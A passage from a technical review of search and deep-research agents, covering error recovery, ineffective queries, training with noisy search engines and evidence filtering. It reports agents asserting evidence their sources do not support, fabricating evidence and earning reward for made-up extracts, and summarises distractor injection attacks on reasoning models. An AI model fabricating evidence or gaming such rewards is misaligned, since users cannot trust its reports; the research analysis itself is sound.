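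Repair also depends on the model and the agent's design. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) compared agents and people searching document collections. When the first query missed the gold document, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro eventually found it in over 90% of cases and people in about 97%, while weaker models rarely did. Larger changes to the query between searches were associated with higher accuracy. *GRASP* (2026) describes a system in which sub-agents take turns answering parts of the question. A sub-agent can retry its own search, but once it commits to an answer, later sub-agents cannot revise it, so $r$ is zero from that point on.

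In ordinary runs, agents sometimes recover from an error and sometimes carry it through to the answer. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, collected 2,790 runs by agents using GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and experts marked the steps that contained harmful errors. Of the runs that reached a correct answer, 36.9% contained at least one such error. The most common error was a gap in the evidence, but runs with such gaps failed less often than runs in which the agent had anchored on one candidate, as with Welles. A bad start also makes later steps worse. When *DeepRewind* (2026) had a GPT-4o agent begin from the least plausible of five competing hypotheses, the share of its accepted conclusions that later evidence overturned rose sharply, to 46.4%.

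### One word in a query

A sensible query can still lead to a bad first hop. In *RE-Searcher*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2025) took queries from search runs and changed one word in each, by substituting a synonym, adding a keyword or deleting one. They sent both versions of each query to Search-R1's search engine, turned each set of results into a vector, and measured the cosine similarity between the two vectors (1 means they point the same way). Many pairs scored below 0.6.

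So two agents that word the same request slightly differently may read quite different pages. But the score measures only how close the results are in topic, not whether they still include the gold document. Some of the large drops may be harmless, while a small drop could still mean that the gold document is missing.

Fu and colleagues also ran agents twice on the same 3,197 questions. GPT-4o was right in only one of the two runs on 8.3% of them. For the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5, which had learned the search format from about a thousand examples, the number of questions answered correctly in only one run was about equal to the number answered correctly in both, or higher. If the two numbers are equal, on average a third of the correct answers in one run would be wrong in the other. Fu and colleagues attribute this to a search environment that amplifies small random differences in wording.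 That is plausible, but they did not repeat the runs with the search results held fixed, so the models' own reasoning may cause some of the instability.

In their most direct test, Fu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini add, remove or replace one word in only the first query of a run. They then let the agent continue from the results and counted the questions that went from right to wrong. Search-R1 lost about 8.6 points more than an agent of the same size that they had trained to state a goal for each search and judge the results against it. The 7B version of that agent lost about as much as GPT-4o. These counts include ordinary variation between runs. GPT-4o gets 8.3% of the questions right in only one of two undisturbed runs, so about 4% would go from right to wrong without any change to the query. Search-R1's larger loss is still good evidence that small agents trained with an outcome reward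 struggle to recover from a slightly worse start.

### Ineffective queries and failed runs

Changing a word at random shows what a small accident can do. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *QREF*, looked at the mistakes an agent makes unprompted. They sampled 300 runs of WebSailor-32B, a 32B search agent, on BrowseComp. WebSailor can send several queries at once, and the runs contained 1,992 such batches. GPT-4.1 read the question and the agent's current reasoning, and labelled a batch ineffective if it had any of three faults:

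- it dropped a distinguishing detail that the agent already knew;
- its queries were too vague;
- its queries all asked for the same thing in slightly different words.

On a sample of 100 batches, GPT-4.1 agreed well with the majority vote of three human raters.

Each fault occurred in more than 20% of the batches, and 47% of the batches had at least one. In one run, the agent had to identify a football defender from clues that included a blog and a title match. It searched for phrases such as "assistant coach defender blog club website" and left out the title match. The results were full of pages about Bristol City, so it answered "Bristol City". A better query would have found a page about the right player, Djimi Traoré.

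Of the 41 runs without an ineffective batch, 11 (27%) ended with a correct answer, compared with 16 of the 259 runs (6%) that had at least one. Failed runs had about three times as many ineffective batches as successful runs, and the gap was already present in the first round of searching.

This is a correlation, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, and hard questions could produce it even if bad queries did no harm. When a question has few distinctive clues, both writing a specific query and finding the answer are difficult. Hard questions also lead to longer runs, which are more likely to include a bad batch. If 47% of batches are ineffective, a run with one batch avoids them 53% of the time, and a run with seven batches only about 1% of the time. The 41 clean runs are therefore likely to be mostly short ones on easier questions. Length may also explain much of the threefold gap. In the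 agents that Liu and colleagues studied, wrong runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones, so at a constant rate of bad queries they would contain about two to three times as many. Difficulty can also explain the gap in the first round, where run length has no effect.

A better test is to improve the queries and see whether the answers improve. When Chen and colleagues added a model that rewrites WebSailor's queries, without their document filter, accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 10.8% to 12.9%. The rewriting cut vague batches by 95% and reduced the other two faults to roughly a third of their previous level. Such a small gain from removing most of the faults suggests that bad queries cause some failures, but far fewer than the comparison of 27% with 6% implies.

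### Repetition in long searches

Some agents search dozens of times on one question, so an early mistake can persist much longer. Liu and colleagues ran six open-weight agents on all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions, with the same retriever, five results per search and a limit of 128 turns. They counted a query as a repeat if the words it shared with the previous query made up at least 85% of the distinct words across the two.

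| Agent | Accuracy | Gold documents found | Median searches | Repeated queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 33 | 5.0% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 30 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 19 | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 21 | 0.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 22 | 0.8% |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 14 | 0.0% |

The rank correlation between the agents' repeat rates and their accuracy is −0.83, but with only six agents, this is weak evidence. Randomly ordered agents would produce a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about 6% of the time, and Liu and colleagues also tested several other habits. Leaving out either gpt-oss-120b or GLM 5.1 weakens the correlation to −0.70. The agents also differ in size and training, which could affect both their accuracy and their repetition. Repeats were also too rare to do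 much damage directly, since at a rate of 1.5%, an agent that searches 30 times wastes less than one search per question.

To rule out question difficulty as an explanation, Liu and colleagues also pooled 4,919 runs and compared agents on the same question. More repetition went with a slightly lower chance of finding a gold document. Repetition no longer predicted whether the answer was right once they accounted for how much of the gold evidence an agent had found. It also stopped being a significant predictor when they allowed for fixed differences between the agents. Finding a gold document mattered far more. On the 366 questions where only some agents found one, those agents answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others.

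The six agents found between 52.0% and 78.7% of the gold documents. They all used the same retriever, so the difference must come from their queries. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) uses the term "search drift" for cases where the retriever could have returned the missing evidence but the agent stopped searching for it. In a single run, this looks the same as a retriever that could never have returned the document, because the passage is missing either way.

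Estimates of how often agents repeat a search depend on what counts as a repeat. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) used models to compare the meaning of 5,577 pairs of consecutive queries and classified 9% as the same search. *ModalSearcher* (2026) counts a repeat only when the queries are very similar and share at least three of five results. By that measure, repeats became less common over 110 steps of reinforcement learning.

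Search agents retrieve the same documents again much more often than they repeat a query. *ITER* (2026) analysed 26,482 runs of Tongyi DeepResearch, with ten results per search. All ten documents were new on the first search, but on average 7.6 were new on the second and 3.9 from the eighth onwards. The agent reworded its queries, but consecutive ones stayed close in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.66 compared with 0.24 for queries from unrelated runs.

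In *A Picture of Agentic Search*, Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026) recorded the queries of Search-R1 and AutoRefine, two agents trained with reinforcement learning. The agents tended to alternate between a substantially new query and an exact copy of an earlier one, and immediate repeats began at the third step. Copies were less common on HotpotQA, which both agents had trained on, than on unfamiliar question sets. Pezzuti and colleagues suggest that the agents' learned ways of rewording a query may not transfer well. Improving the ranking of the search results hardly changed the pattern. The 3B Search-R1 model usually answered without searching, but one of its runs on an open-ended question set reached 186 steps.

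An agent that repeats a search may be stuck, or it may be checking a fact. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) examined more than 14 million real search requests from agents and found that repetition reached 43% by the ninth step in one type of session. The logs do not record whether the agents succeeded.

Repeated and useless results also stay in the transcript. In the runs that Liu and colleagues analysed, between 78% and 94% of searches added no new evidence, yet each search could add five excerpts of up to 512 tokens each. Thirty searches can therefore add about 77,000 tokens. These excerpts filled 66–85% of the agents' context (the text the model receives as input), while the pages the agents chose to open in full took up only 2–16%. Excerpts took up the largest share of context in Tongyi DeepResearch, which ended 38% of its runs without an answer, mostly because it ran out of room.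 Across the six agents, however, the amount of text in the context had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.16). GLM 5.1 was the most accurate and had the least text, but DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 were nearly as accurate with at least as much text on average as gpt-oss-120b, the least accurate agent.

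## What the training environment teaches an agent about noise

The six agents that Liu and colleagues compared all used the same retriever, yet some found far more of the gold documents than others. Agents learn their search habits in training, and the search engine they train with affects which habits earn a reward. An agent gains nothing from searching if the engine returns only noise, and it gets little practice with bad results if the engine nearly always returns the right page.

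### Training with better and worse search engines

In their follow-up to Search-R1, Jin and colleagues trained the same 7B base model four times with PPO and changed only the search engine. Every engine returned three passages of about 200 tokens from the 2018 copy of Wikipedia. One returned random passages, and another was BM25. The other two used E5, one comparing the query with every passage (exact) and the other using a faster method that misses some good matches (approximate). The table shows each engine's recall (how often it returns the needed text) and the trained agent's EM.

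| Engine | Recall, average | EM, average of seven sets | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 0.0% | 24.1% | 21.7% | 26.9% | 5.8% | 23.4% |
| BM25 | 17.6% | 35.2% | 40.4% | 37.0% | 13.7% | 28.0% |
| E5, approximate | 26.1% | 37.9% | 37.2% | 28.7% | 13.7% | 40.0% |
| E5, exact | 30.4% | 43.0% | 43.3% | 38.2% | 19.6% | 42.4% |

With random passages, the agent soon stopped searching. It averaged 24.1%, slightly below the 27.6% that the same model reached after reinforcement learning with no search engine. So under constant noise the agent learned to avoid the tool, which is reasonable when no search helps, rather than to tell good passages from bad ones. With BM25, the agent searched more and more as training went on, rewording its queries to make up for weak results. With exact E5, it settled on a moderate number of searches, and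 training was more stable.

BM25 did better on 2WikiMultihopQA, where it had the highest recall of the four engines and its agent beat the one with approximate E5 by 8.3 points. Many of those questions contain the name of the person or film they are about, which probably suits an engine that matches words.

One example from Jin and colleagues shows all three habits. The question is which Hells Angel stabbed and beat a man at a 1969 rock concert in the United States, and the answer is Alan Passaro. The agent trained on random passages didn't search, assumed the concert was Woodstock, and answered "Manson". The BM25 agent identified the Altamont concert from its first search. Its next two queries were nearly identical, and both returned a page about the Rolling Stones that described fossil insects named after the band. It then named Ronnie Biggs in its reasoning but answered with a different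 name, and neither name appears in the passages shown. The agent with exact E5 searched once, found a page about the victim's death, and answered correctly.

Each agent in the table was tested with the engine it had trained with, so each score reflects both what the agent learned and how good its engine was. To separate the two, Jin and colleagues swapped the engines at test time on 512 questions: all 125 from Bamboogle, 198 graduate-level science questions and 189 short factual ones. On Bamboogle, the BM25-trained agent scored 28.0% with BM25 and 42.4% with exact E5, the same score as the agent that had trained with exact E5. The 14-point gap between the two agents therefore came from the engine they used at test time. With Google, all three agents did better still, scoring between 49.6% and 56.0%, a range of only eight questions.

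This suggests that training with a mediocre search engine does little lasting harm. However, the test included only one multi-hop set, Bamboogle, and left out the agent trained on random passages. That agent had learned not to search, and it probably would have kept avoiding searches with a better engine, because an agent that never sends a query never receives the improved results.

A good search engine also doesn't guarantee that the agent relies on what it reads. Another printed example asks which celebrated American animator's style the French film *Delicatessen* follows, and the reference answer is Terry Gilliam. The agent with exact E5 read that the film was "presented by Terry Gilliam" in North America, then found a page about a different animator, Joseph Barbera. It answered Gilliam and wrote that it had found the film to be in his style. Neither passage supports that claim, but the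 answer would earn the full reward. The BM25 agent found nothing useful in three searches, wrote that it lacked the information, and gave no answer, which would earn zero.

The same problem arises when the document collection has gaps. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026), a study of about 100 training runs, found that the retrieval environment affected final performance more than the training algorithm or its settings did. If the collection lacks the documents needed to answer a question, an agent can earn the reward only by guessing from memory, and the update then reinforces the guess. Even a small amount of false text can have a similar effect. After *SOAR* (2026) corrupted 5% of the training samples, Search-R1's rate of evidence fabrication rose by 2.15%.

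### A search engine with adjustable noise

With a real search engine, researchers cannot choose how much noise the agent sees. In *ZEROSEARCH*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) replaced the engine during training with a language model that writes the search results. To build this simulator, they recorded a model using a real search engine. Another model then judged whether each returned document contained enough information to answer its query, and labelled it "useful" or "noisy". They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on these labelled query-document pairs.

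During reinforcement learning, the search simulator is prompted to act as Google. The prompt includes the agent's query, the original question and the correct answer, and requests five "useful" or "noisy" documents of about 30 words each. Switching between these two words changes the kind of results the simulator returns.

For a question about who came second in the 2018 Tour de France, the useful results included a ranking that correctly put Tom Dumoulin second. The noisy results were hard distractors about the prize money for second place, an unrelated time gap and a runner-up from 1978. The useful results also contained errors. The same ranking put Geraint Thomas, who won the race, in third place. Training does not penalize such errors as long as they do not affect the final answer.

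Let $t$ be the fraction of training completed, from 0 to 1. The probability of noisy results is then

$$p(t) = p_0 + (p_1 - p_0)\,\frac{b^{t} - 1}{b - 1}$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the starting and final probabilities and $b$ is 4 by default. If the noise rises from 0 to 0.5, then halfway through training $4^{0.5} = 2$, the fraction is $(2-1)/(4-1) = 1/3$, and the probability is about 0.17. A straight line would have reached 0.25 by then. The probability is 0.07 after a quarter of training and 0.30 after three quarters, so most of the increase comes late. Sun and colleagues designed this noise curriculum so that the agent could learn the format and the basic task before it had to cope with bad results.

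At test time, every agent used Google. The 7B base model averaged 40.9% EM after training with the simulator, compared with 39.5% for Search-R1, which trained with Google. The gain came mainly from two single-hop sets, PopQA and TriviaQA. On the four multi-hop sets, both agents averaged 29.3%. The simulator is therefore about as good as Google for training agents to answer multi-hop questions, and much cheaper. Sun and colleagues estimate that a training run of 64,000 searches costs $71 with the simulator and $587 with Google.

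Sun and colleagues tested whether the rising schedule helped by training two 3B models with it and two with the noise probability fixed at 0.5.

| Model | Rising noise | Fixed 50% noise | Rising, MuSiQue | Fixed, MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.47 | 32.59 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 36.07 | 34.84 | 13.8 | 14.2 |

The rising schedule did better on average for both models, but the comparison changed both the schedule and the total amount of noise. For Qwen2.5-3B, the noise rose from 0 to only 0.25, so that agent saw noisy results in about 10% of its searches over the whole run, while the agent it was compared with saw them in 50%. For LLaMA, the noise rose from 0.25 to 0.5, an average of about 35%. The schedule may have helped, but less noise alone could have produced the same gain. A fair test would compare the rising schedule with constant noise of 10% for Qwen and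 35% for LLaMA.

The gains of 1.9 and 1.2 points are also small for tests of this size. The scores on the six larger sets are all multiples of 0.2, which fits samples of 500 questions, and the Bamboogle scores fit a sample of 72. With samples of those sizes, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of roughly 1.3 points. On PopQA, fixed noise did better for both models.

When the simulator in ZeroSearch produces noisy results, all five documents are noisy, so the agent gets more practice at recognising a failed search and trying again than at choosing between a gold document and a convincing distractor. The simulator is also given the final answer, so in useful mode it may reveal the answer to a multi-hop question in response to a vague first query, which a real engine would rarely do.

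### Gold documents among distractors

*RAG-RL* (Huang, Madala and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to pick out gold documents among distractors. Instead of searching, the model receives a question with all its gold documents and some distractors in random order, then answers and cites the documents it used. A correct answer earns 5 points. Citing gold documents earns up to 5 more, depending on the share cited, and each wrong citation loses 2. Correct formatting earns a small reward.

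The amount of noise depends on a difficulty level $l$. A question with $j$ gold documents and $k$ available distractors receives

$$d = \min\big(\max(l + 2 - j,\ 0),\ k\big)$$

distractors. At level 1, a two-hop question gets one distractor and a four-hop question gets none. At the highest level, which is 20 for MuSiQue, a two-hop question gets every distractor available.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 5,000 questions from each dataset, using three schedules. "Max" kept the noise at the highest level throughout, "linear" raised it step by step, and "min-max" used the lowest level for the first half of training and the highest for the second. Their main measure, joint F1, is the harmonic mean of the F1 scores for answers and citations. These are the results on MuSiQue:

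| Training | Joint F1, with distractors | Answer F1, with distractors | Answer F1, gold documents only | Answer F1 lost to distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.61 | 25.88 | 41.16 | 15.28 |
| Max | 46.20 | 40.91 | 54.64 | 13.73 |
| Linear | 51.14 | 44.68 | 61.10 | 16.42 |
| Min-max | 54.49 | 47.18 | 65.06 | 17.88 |

Min-max was best on MuSiQue and HotpotQA. On 2WikiMultihopQA, linear was best, with a joint F1 of 75.40 (against 73.46 for min-max), because its citations were much better. Min-max still had the higher answer F1 there, at 70.77 to 68.92. With about 20,000 training questions, the order on MuSiQue was the same, and min-max led max by 61.40 to 53.80. Min-max also improved answers on longer chains, raising the answer F1 on four-hop questions from 39.2 to 51.2, a slightly larger gain than on two-hop questions.

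The last column of the table gives reason to doubt that this is robustness to noise. The min-max model scored higher than the max model with distractors, but its lead was even larger without them, because it lost 17.9 points when distractors were added and the max model lost 13.7. So easier examples made the model a better reader in general but didn't make it less sensitive to distractors. Min-max is still the better choice if the goal is the highest score in a noisy setting.

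Huang and colleagues also shuffled the linear schedule's examples. The joint F1 was 51.07 in random order and 51.14 in rising order, a negligible difference, so the benefit came from having easy examples in the training set, regardless of when they appeared. This may also explain ZeroSearch's result, since its rising schedule gave the agent many more easy searches than the fixed one.

Easy examples probably help because GRPO learns nothing from a question when all the attempts earn the same reward, which happens more often when the question comes with 18 distractors. Huang and colleagues tested a related idea by sorting questions by whether the untrained model answered them correctly at least once in eight attempts. Training on the questions it had answered gave a joint F1 of 46.97 on MuSiQue, while training on the others gave 44.52.

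Much of the gain may come from learning the output format rather than from handling noise. In another test, Huang and colleagues rewarded only the correct format, regardless of whether the answer and citations were right. With the min-max schedule, this alone raised the joint F1 on MuSiQue from 25.61 to 41.75, more than half of the total improvement. The untrained model apparently lost many points for the way it presented its answers and citations.

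Because the gold documents are always present, the model also never has to recognize that evidence is missing. An agent that runs its own searches would often fail to find the evidence it needs. Huang and colleagues suggest training the model to reply that a question is unanswerable.

### Clean and noisy attempts at the same task

ZeroSearch and RAG-RL both set the noise in advance. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes *NoisyAgent*, a method that raises the noise only when the agent can cope with it. Its tasks are customer service, food delivery and travel booking, so this is evidence about agents with tools in general, not about search.

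For each task, the agent makes some attempts in a clean environment and some in a noisy one. In the noisy ones, another model makes the simulated user vague, inconsistent or long-winded, or alters the tools' output. A tool may return an error, a cut-off result, false information or unnecessary detail. When the gap between the agent's success rates in the two environments falls below five percentage points, the training program makes the noise harsher and applies it to more of the attempts, up to half of them.

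NoisyAgent also changes how GRPO compares rollouts by calculating advantages separately for each environment. Suppose three of four clean attempts succeed and one of four noisy attempts does. Comparing all eight together would give every success an advantage of +1 and every failure −1, so an agent that failed because its tools were broken would be penalized as much as one that failed with working tools. With separate calculations, the noisy success gets +1.73 and each clean success +0.58, while each noisy failure gets −0.58 and the clean failure −1.73.

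The most informative experiment tested Qwen3-8B on food-delivery tasks with parts of the method removed one at a time. The scores are success rates averaged over four runs.

| Training | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75% | 13.75% |
| Reinforcement learning without noise | 16.00% | 21.25% |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| Clean and noisy attempts, fixed difficulty | 20.00% | 21.50% |
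| Full method, with rising difficulty | 21.50% | 22.25% |

Agents trained with noise in every attempt did worse than agents trained with no noise, even on the noisy test, and little better than an untrained agent. Mixing in clean attempts accounts for most of the gain. Raising the difficulty during training added only 1.5 points on the noisy test, or about six more successes in 400 attempts, which could easily be chance. RAG-RL's shuffling experiment also suggests that including easy cases matters more than the order in which the agent sees them.

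In the retail tasks, the agent trained with noise made 11.4 tool calls per task under noise, compared with 13.7 for the agent trained without noise, so it was less likely to keep calling tools that gave bad results. In clean conditions, the two made a similar number of calls.

The full method beat ordinary reinforcement learning in all six domains and for both model sizes, with larger gains on the noisy tests than on the clean ones. However, the training noise closely matched the test noise. The benchmark comes from an overlapping group of researchers and uses the same division into noise from users and noise from tools. It remains unclear how the agent would handle a kind of noise absent from its training.

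### Rewarding the model for finding the helpful passage

In all these experiments, the model could earn most or all of its answer reward without showing that it had relied on the right passage. Lee and colleagues, who built NoisyBench, also built a training set called NoisyInstruct to test whether a more specific reward would help. Each example has a question and an answer, and the prompt may also include a hint with helpful information, a distractor, or both. The questions come from a general training collection published by Nvidia, and the distractors include random documents, unrelated chats and hard distractors written by a language model.

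Lee and colleagues argue that an outcome reward alone cannot show whether a wrong answer came from missing knowledge or from a distractor, or whether a correct answer came from the text or from memory. They therefore added a rationale-aware reward (RARE). As the model reasons, it copies or paraphrases the helpful information between "reference" tags, and a judge model compares this with the hint. The model receives the reward only if the two match.

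Lee and colleagues compared five options on NoisyBench: the untrained model, a special prompt, supervised training on example answers, GRPO with the outcome reward, and GRPO with both rewards. The table shows the results with hard distractors.

| Model and test | Untrained | Special prompt | Supervised training | Outcome reward | Outcome reward and RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, average | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
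| Qwen3-4B, MuSiQue | 17.5 | 22.0 | 16.2 | 22.4 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, average | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MuSiQue | 8.1 | 13.1 | 7.1 | 34.3 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, average | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, MuSiQue | 46.5 | 52.5 | 22.9 | 50.3 | 51.9 |

On average, reinforcement learning helped the two smaller models considerably, and RARE added about two points for each model. Supervised training hurt both Qwen models, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the models forgetting skills they already had. The 30B model gained little from any method, perhaps because it was already more robust.

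The harmonic mean exaggerates some of these gains, as it does with the headline figure from NoisyBench. The 8B model's average rose from 6.3 to 25.6, but it would have reached only 7.1 if the model's score on the simulated shop test had stayed at 0.8 instead of rising to 7.2.

The random-document results contain a clearer error. For Qwen3-4B with both rewards, Lee and colleagues report an average of 55.5, which is 55% above the untrained model. The harmonic mean of the 11 scores in that row is about 44.6, so the true improvement is about 25%. Even the ordinary average is lower than reported, at 51.0. Most of the gain over the outcome reward alone, which scored 38.1, comes from one reasoning test on which the score doubled. The averages with hard distractors match their columns.

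The scores on MuSiQue and MultihopRAG matter most for a search agent, and RARE didn't improve on the outcome reward there. With hard distractors, its effect across the three models and two datasets ranged from a loss of four points to a gain of four, and averaged almost zero. One possible reason is that Lee and colleagues produced the training distractors in the same way as those for NoisyBench's reasoning, alignment and tool tests. The models may have learned to recognise that style of text, which would help less with the multi-hop datasets' own distractors. RARE also requires a labelled helpful passage for every training question, and a search agent would need one for every hop.

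### Reinforcement learning without distractors

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* that ordinary reinforcement learning on clean prompts made a model less robust. If training on noisy prompts improves robustness, training on clean ones might be expected to help a little too, because it makes models reason better. They compared two versions of OLMo-2-7B, an open model. Both had gone through supervised training and preference training, in which a model learns to favour better answers over worse ones. One had then also gone through reinforcement learning with an outcome reward on problems whose answers a program can check.

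Both versions answered mathematics problems and multiple-choice knowledge questions, with and without a distractor. Each distractor was an instruction to do an unrelated task, such as an arithmetic problem, a logic puzzle or a coding exercise. According to Zhang and colleagues, reinforcement learning improved accuracy without distractors but made the model more vulnerable to them. They suggest that this training rewards persistent reasoning, which the model then also applies to the distractor.

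The column labels in their table are probably swapped. As printed, the table shows that the version with reinforcement learning is more robust, which contradicts both the text and the table's caption. If the labels are swapped, the additional training lowered accuracy on the knowledge questions with distractors from 5–17% to 1–5%, depending on the type of distractor. It lowered accuracy on mathematics with distractors by one to four points. Without distractors, it raised accuracy by 2.2 points on mathematics and 0.3 points on the knowledge questions.

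Even with the labels corrected, this is weak evidence about search agents. It involves one pair of models, and an instruction to solve a different problem is more distracting than an irrelevant page. The errors also differ, since a model that follows such an instruction has misjudged whose instructions to follow, while an agent that takes Welles for the author of *The Trial* has misread a document. The result still fits the rest of the evidence in one respect, which is that a model rewarded only on clean prompts has had no reason to learn that it may need to ignore part of a prompt.

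Zhang and colleagues also trained models to resist these attacks. They collected about 5,100 answers in which strong models had ignored the distractor and solved the original problem. Supervised training on these answers raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the knowledge questions under attack from 4.5% to 55.8%, while preference training alone changed it by less than one point. On NoisyBench, by contrast, supervised training lowered Qwen3-4B's average from 24.6 to 16.7. The quality of the example answers may explain part of the difference, since Zhang and colleagues filtered theirs heavily. Their training distractors also came from the same five kinds of task as the test distractors, so the models could succeed by learning to recognize those particular attacks.

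## Filtering documents before reasoning on them

ZeroSearch, RAG-RL and NoisyAgent train the agent on noisy text so that it learns to handle the noise. In other methods, the agent or a helper model writes a short extract of the useful facts after each search, and the agent reasons from that extract.

In the Kafka example, the page about the film may mention further down that Kafka wrote the novel. A good extract would be the single sentence "Franz Kafka wrote the novel *The Trial*". By the third hop, the agent would be working from two such sentences instead of six passages. Longer searches could see a much larger reduction in context, since search excerpts fill most of it.

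Filtering can fail because the model writing the extract reads the same distractors as the agent. It may write "Orson Welles wrote *The Trial*", which is worse than the page itself because it leaves out the clue that exposes the mistake. Kim (2025), in *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, tested this with Flan-T5-large, a small model that summarised search results for Llama-3.1-8B, which then answered from the summary. Adding irrelevant or factually wrong passages to the ones that contained the answer lowered accuracy by 5.68% to 15.92%. In Kim's example, the summary either omits the key fact or states a wrong one. Irrelevant passages did less damage to more capable summarisers. To make the summariser more robust, Kim trains it on passages with added noise, using target summaries written only from passages that contain the answer.

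An extract can also leave out a fact that a later hop needs. Suppose the original question is about a river, and the second search returns a page saying that Kafka was born in Prague. If the filter keeps only what helps to answer the original question, it drops the page because the page doesn't mention a river, and the agent doesn't get the name of the city it needs to look up.

Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, measured how often a passage that does not help answer a question on its own still helps a search agent. They ran a Qwen2.5-7B agent on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, deleted each passage it had read, one at a time, and replayed the run from that point. They also gave each passage, with the question, to a model that had seen nothing else. Of 23,322 passages, 35.7% did not improve the second model's answer, but the agent did worse without them. For example,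 one question was about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. A passage naming Linda Lingle as that governor does not mention her party, but it gave the agent the name for its next query.

The 35.7% may be too high. "Worse" can mean a single extra turn, and agents are sensitive to small changes in their search results, so some of these passages may have mattered only by chance. But passages do influence the agent's next query. Names that distinguished relevant documents from irrelevant ones appeared in that query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant documents. A filter for multi-hop questions therefore has to judge a passage against the current step as well as the final question.

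*Navigating Sparse Evidence* (2026), which studies an agent that searches page images, tested letting the agent recover pages that the filter had dropped. This slightly hurt performance on questions about slide decks. The filter had dropped few pages, and the agent could not make good use of the ones it recovered. The result might differ on questions with more hops.

### AutoRefine

*Search and Refine During Think* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds one step to the Search-R1 loop. After each search returns three documents, the model summarises them between "refine" tags before it continues. The same model searches and summarises with the whole transcript in its context, so it can judge a passage against both the question and what it has already found. The documents stay in the transcript, so the agent can go back to them if its summary was wrong, but the summary adds 100–200 tokens to the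 600 or more in the documents.

Training uses GRPO with five rollouts per question. The reward is the F1 score of the answer, or 0.1 if that score is zero but the rollout's extracts contain every word of the correct answer. Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, this small reward can have as much effect as a full reward of 1. If all five Kafka rollouts answer wrongly and one has "Vltava" in an extract, that rollout gets an advantage of +2 and the others get −0.5, the same values that a single correct answer would produce. The model can therefore learn from hard questions on which an outcome reward would give every rollout zero. When another rollout in the group succeeds, the 0.1 raises the advantage only from −0.5 to about −0.3.

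This reward relies on a crude check for the final answer, so an extract that gives only the intermediate fact that Kafka was born in Prague earns nothing. The check does not compare the extract with the documents, so a model that writes "Vltava" from memory also earns the 0.1. If a question asks which of two films has the younger director, almost any extract will contain the answer, because the answer is one of the two titles. *SIGHT* (2026) uses a similar check with a reward of 0.2. *SEEDS* (2026) rewards document choice instead, so the agent can earn credit for intermediate hops. Its agent sees previews and decides which documents to open, earning credit for each gold document and losing credit for opening unhelpful ones. This requires a dataset that labels its gold documents, such as HotpotQA.

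Shi and colleagues tested AutoRefine without the extract reward, then without both the reward and the extract. The table shows average exact match (EM) for Qwen2.5-3B on the three single-hop and four multi-hop test sets.

| Model and test sets | Extract and reward | Extract only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, single-hop | 51.2% | 47.7% | 47.5% |
| Base, multi-hop | 32.5% | 30.1% | 18.9% |
| Instruction-tuned, single-hop | 49.3% | 47.8% | 46.6% |
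| Instruction-tuned, multi-hop | 32.2% | 27.2% | 23.3% |

Writing an extract helped mainly on multi-hop questions, while rewarding the extract helped on all question types. The 11-point gain for the base model probably overstates the value of filtering, and the 4-point gain for the instruction-tuned model is a better guide. Without the extract step, the base model scored about the same as the Search-R1 base model, whose printed reasoning is gibberish, and Jin and colleagues greatly improved a similar model with a format reward alone.

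Even that gain may not come from ignoring noise, because the extract step also made the agents search more often and more successfully. On multi-hop questions, more than half of AutoRefine's searches returned a passage containing the answer, compared with 30–40% for Search-R1 and ReSearch. In one example, the question asks for the father of the father of modern experimental psychology. All three agents found a page identifying Wilhelm Wundt as the father of the field. Search-R1 and ReSearch answered "Wilhelm Wundt". AutoRefine wrote an extract saying that Wundt was the father of experimental psychology, then searched for Wundt's father and answered correctly. The page was relevant, so the extract helped the agent recognize that it had completed only one hop.

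Shi and colleagues also varied the number of documents per query from one to seven at test time. AutoRefine's lead was largest, about nine points, with five documents, as one would expect if the extract helps with noise. But it also led with a single document per query, when there was little to filter.

### An extract that earns no reward

*R-Search* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write its evidence only once, after its last search and before its answer. This cannot prevent a search for Welles's birthplace, but it lets the agent review everything it has read.

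Zhao and colleagues score the evidence by having a separate model, Llama-3.2-3B, answer the question from it. This model stays fixed during training, and the F1 score of its answer becomes a reward for the agent. Unlike AutoRefine's word check, this reward depends on whether the model can reach the answer from the evidence, so a list of candidate names is not enough. But the method does not check the evidence against the documents, so evidence that the agent made up will earn the full reward if it leads to the right answer.

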